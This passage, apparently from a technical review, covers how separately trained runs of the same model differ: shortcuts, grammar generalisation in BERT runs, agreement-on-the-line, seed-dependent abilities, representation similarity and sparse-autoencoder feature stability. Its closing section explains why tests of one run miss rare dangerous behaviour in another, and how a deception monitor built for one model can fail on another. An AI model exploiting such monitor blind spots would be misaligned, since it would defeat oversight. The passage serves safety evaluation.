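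Some failures under distribution shift come from a shortcut that every run learns, not from underspecification. For example, some skin lesion classifiers rely on the surgical ink that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. If ink helps predict cancer in the training data, every accurate run is likely to use it, and all the runs will fail together on unmarked skin. Looking for disagreement between runs, which can reveal underspecification, would not reveal this shortcut because all the runs share it.

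### Fine-tuned models and grammar

McCoy and colleagues also tested their 100 BERT models on grammar. A model can do well on ordinary examples by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This rule fails on pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". The table gives accuracy on pairs of this kind, where guessing would score 50%.

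| Grammar involved | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped subject and object | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On the ordinary test, all the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They started from the same pretrained weights, and their training differed only in the starting weights of a new last layer and the order of the training examples. A shared training history usually makes models agree more, but these models still handled grammar differently.

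Runs can behave similarly even on unfamiliar data. Nearly all of them failed on passives in the same way, and they performed fairly consistently on five of the test's six main categories. The large differences arose where the training examples did little to favor grammar over word overlap. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding training data that cover more grammatical constructions, or using models with a stronger built-in preference for the right kind of rule.

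*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models. The models that used grammar and those that relied on word overlap lay in separate valleys of the loss landscape. Loss barriers don't reliably indicate different predictions, but here they matched a difference in behaviour.

### Agreement-on-the-line

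Models' accuracy on new data is often predictable from their accuracy on familiar data, and so is their agreement. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, build on an earlier finding about networks trained from scratch. If one plots many networks' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often lie close to a line. When they do, the agreement between pairs of networks lies close to the same line:

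Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = a·Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ reverses the function Φ from item response theory, turning a probability back into an unrestricted number. This makes it possible to estimate accuracy on new data without labelling any of them. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of familiar inputs and 75% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 60%. The line through these points has a ≈ 0.96 and b ≈ −0.55. A model with an accuracy of 85% on familiar data should then have an accuracy of about 67% on the new data.

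The method can also show when it does not apply. On Camelyon17, a collection of medical images from several hospitals, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a straight line.

Fine-tuned models need more care than networks trained from scratch. Saxena and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time and measured the average error of the predicted scores as a percentage of the true scores.

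| What differed between runs | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions on Amazon text | Questions on Reddit text | Sentence pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weights of the last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Choice of training examples | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Only randomizing the last layer's starting weights reliably made agreement and accuracy follow the same line. With the other sources of randomness, the models' predictions stayed too similar on new data, so the method tended to overestimate their accuracy.

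Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) developed a theory for networks with random, fixed hidden weights in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*. They measured disagreement by the expected squared difference, as D does, and considered runs that shared their training data, their hidden weights or neither. Whether disagreement follows a line depends on what the runs share and on how large the network is compared with the training set. When it does, the line has the same slope as the line for error, but its intercept can differ, which would bias the estimates. With a penalty on large weights, the relationship is only approximately linear.

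Disagreement also does not depend on the true labels. If the correct answer for an input changes, the models agree as often as before, but their accuracy falls.

Agreement-on-the-line is consistent with the results on underspecification. Saxena and colleagues varied the length of training to get models with widely different accuracy. The line describes the trend across that range, but it can't distinguish between runs that are equally accurate on familiar data. The 100 BERT models differed by only 1.2 percentage points on the ordinary test, so any line of moderate slope would predict nearly the same grammar score for all of them, but their actual scores on swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66%.

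### Abilities that depend on the seed

Training runs sometimes split into those that acquire an ability and those that don't, with few in between. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low.

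The smallest models never succeeded. A group of successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, and the share of successful runs then rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model at each size might see a sudden jump and conclude that the ability requires a particular size.

Disagreement between training runs need not fall steadily as models grow. If a share p of runs acquires an ability, the probability that only one of two runs has it is 2p(1 − p). If p rises with model size from 5% to 50% and then to 95%, this probability rises from 9.5% to 50% and then falls back to 9.5%. Larger models therefore agree more reliably only once most runs acquire the ability.

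Zhao and colleagues found an example in models that turn statements into questions. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, English speakers move the main auxiliary verb, "will". A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "can", and gives an ungrammatical question. The training questions fitted both rules, while other training sentences mostly favoured the grammatical one. On test sentences that distinguished the rules, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The six-layer models applied one rule consistently, and the seed affected which one.

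Repeating this experiment with large language models would be very expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models with random weights and continued training them 80 times. Multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training text. Runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group that could not answer in the required format and a group that scored at least as well as guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about as well as guessing or better. The training loss varied smoothly between runs, with no such split, so runs with similar average losses could still differ in whether they could answer in the required format.

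In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in ordinary pretraining. They examined ten Pythia runs at each of five model sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat an earlier sequence, while all ten runs did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned the task earlier on average.

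The ability appeared abruptly when several attention heads learned to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the last saved version of the model that had failed. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that these patterns were what the model had been missing.

A larger model can also vary more from one fine-tuning run to the next. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Base and the larger BERT-Large 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of the true error rate across runs was 0.21 percentage points for BERT-Base and 2.08 for BERT-Large, about 100 times the variance. Some BERT-Large runs therefore produced genuinely better models than others, unlike the image-classifier runs in the same study.

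### Similar outputs from different representations

Two models can also make nearly the same predictions while representing their inputs differently. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that compute a vector f(x) for each input and a vector g(y) for each label or next token. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), as in most classifiers and language models.

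If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, the vectors must be related by an invertible linear transformation. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this need not hold when the probabilities are only nearly the same.

Suppose two models both give a photograph a 99.98% probability of showing a cat. The first gives "dog" 100 times the probability of "truck", and the second reverses that ratio. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.0009, because both labels are so unlikely. But f(x) must fit "dog" better than "truck" in the first model and worse in the second.

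Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models on this principle. Lengthening the label vectors made the predictions more confident and reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. But a measure of similarity between the models' input vectors, which equals 1 for linearly related vectors, stayed at or below 0.001. Near-minimal loss therefore does not guarantee similar representations, even when it guarantees similar predictions.

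The evidence from trained networks is weaker. In two CIFAR-10 runs with nearly equal test losses, the representations of trucks lay between those of cars and ships in one run and between those of cars and horses in the other. But these networks represented each image with only two numbers, and their predictions were not close, with a KL divergence of 1.13 between them.

Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance that compares log-probabilities, including those of very unlikely labels. If two models are ε apart by this distance and the vectors have M entries, the researchers' measure of dissimilarity between representations is at most 2Mε. That measure is at most 1 for the models of interest, so with M = 1,000, the bound is useful only if ε is below 0.0005. In small artificial tasks, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations.

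### Features that change with the seed

Researchers often study a model's representations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each internal vector of the model as a sum of a few of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained such autoencoders on the same language model with different seeds. For one layer of Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% of features appeared under different seeds.

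This is a difference between runs of the analysis tool on the same language model. Finding only 30% of features in common between two language models would therefore not show that the models differ. The share of features that match also depends on dictionary size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches across seeds for 91.8% of features in a dictionary of 512, but only 54.5% in one of 32,768, although the number of matched features rose from 470 to 17,856.

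In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others. Many features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing features from this unstable group affected GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

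The unstable features often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Their individual directions differed between runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace each time. This seems similar to the way many different pairs of directions can describe the same plane.

### Evidence that representations converge

Other work finds that separate models' representations have much in common. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) studies a small transformer and a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and argues that training runs with different seeds learn the same features up to a rotation. The individual entries of the feature directions therefore match only after alignment. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small language models trained with different seeds and found very similar large-scale structure, with some differences it did not explain.

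In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it as the claim that as networks get larger, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when they work with different kinds of data, such as images and text. One way to test this is to find each input's nearest neighbours in two models and count how many the models share. Evidence from this overlap has held up better than evidence from measures of overall geometry.

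*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the conclusion that only local neighbourhoods converge. The earlier comparisons changed two things at once: whether they looked at nearby or distant inputs, and whether they compared which inputs are related or the exact distances between them. Measured convergence therefore depends partly on the choice of measure.

Models with similar average predictions can also disagree on individual inputs. In *Let's disagree to agree*, Cheung, Grant and colleagues (2024) collected 1,355 vision models and selected the 1,000 images on which the models agreed least. Even highly accurate models disagreed on these images. In a separate test with 200 models, pictures of squares placed at random distances distinguished convolutional networks from attention-based ones much more clearly than ordinary photographs did.

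### What one model's tests reveal about another

Suppose a developer tests one run for a dangerous behaviour and then deploys another run of the same procedure. If the inputs that trigger the behaviour are a fraction w = 0.0001 of all inputs, the two runs could differ completely on every one of them even when D is only 0.0001, because D/w = 1. If the triggers never occur in the data on which the developer measured D, even D = 0 doesn't limit how much the runs differ on them. Results from one run are good evidence about another run's average performance on similar data, but weak evidence about rare behaviour.

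Showing that a failure is rare takes many training runs. If none of ten randomly chosen seeds produces the failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its frequency is still 26% of seeds. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure. Testing the model that will be deployed avoids this problem, but the test must still include the inputs that matter. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing required behaviours directly wherever good average performance does not guarantee them.

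Disagreement can help find such inputs. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict how far other models' nearest neighbours for an image would match, given one vision model's representation of that image. The predictions correlated with the measured overlap at 0.70 to 0.77. The models differed in design and training data as well as seed, so the result may not apply to repeated runs of one procedure.

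Explanations of a model's internal workings need similar checks. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against treating a circuit found in a model trained on disease data as an explanation of the disease unless the circuit also appears in models trained with other seeds. Even when two runs share a feature, a monitoring tool built for one may fail on the other. If the direction (1, 0) signals deception in one model and the other model's representation is rotated by 90 degrees, that direction measures something else in the second model. A developer would have to align the two representations, then check that the tool still detects deception in the second model.
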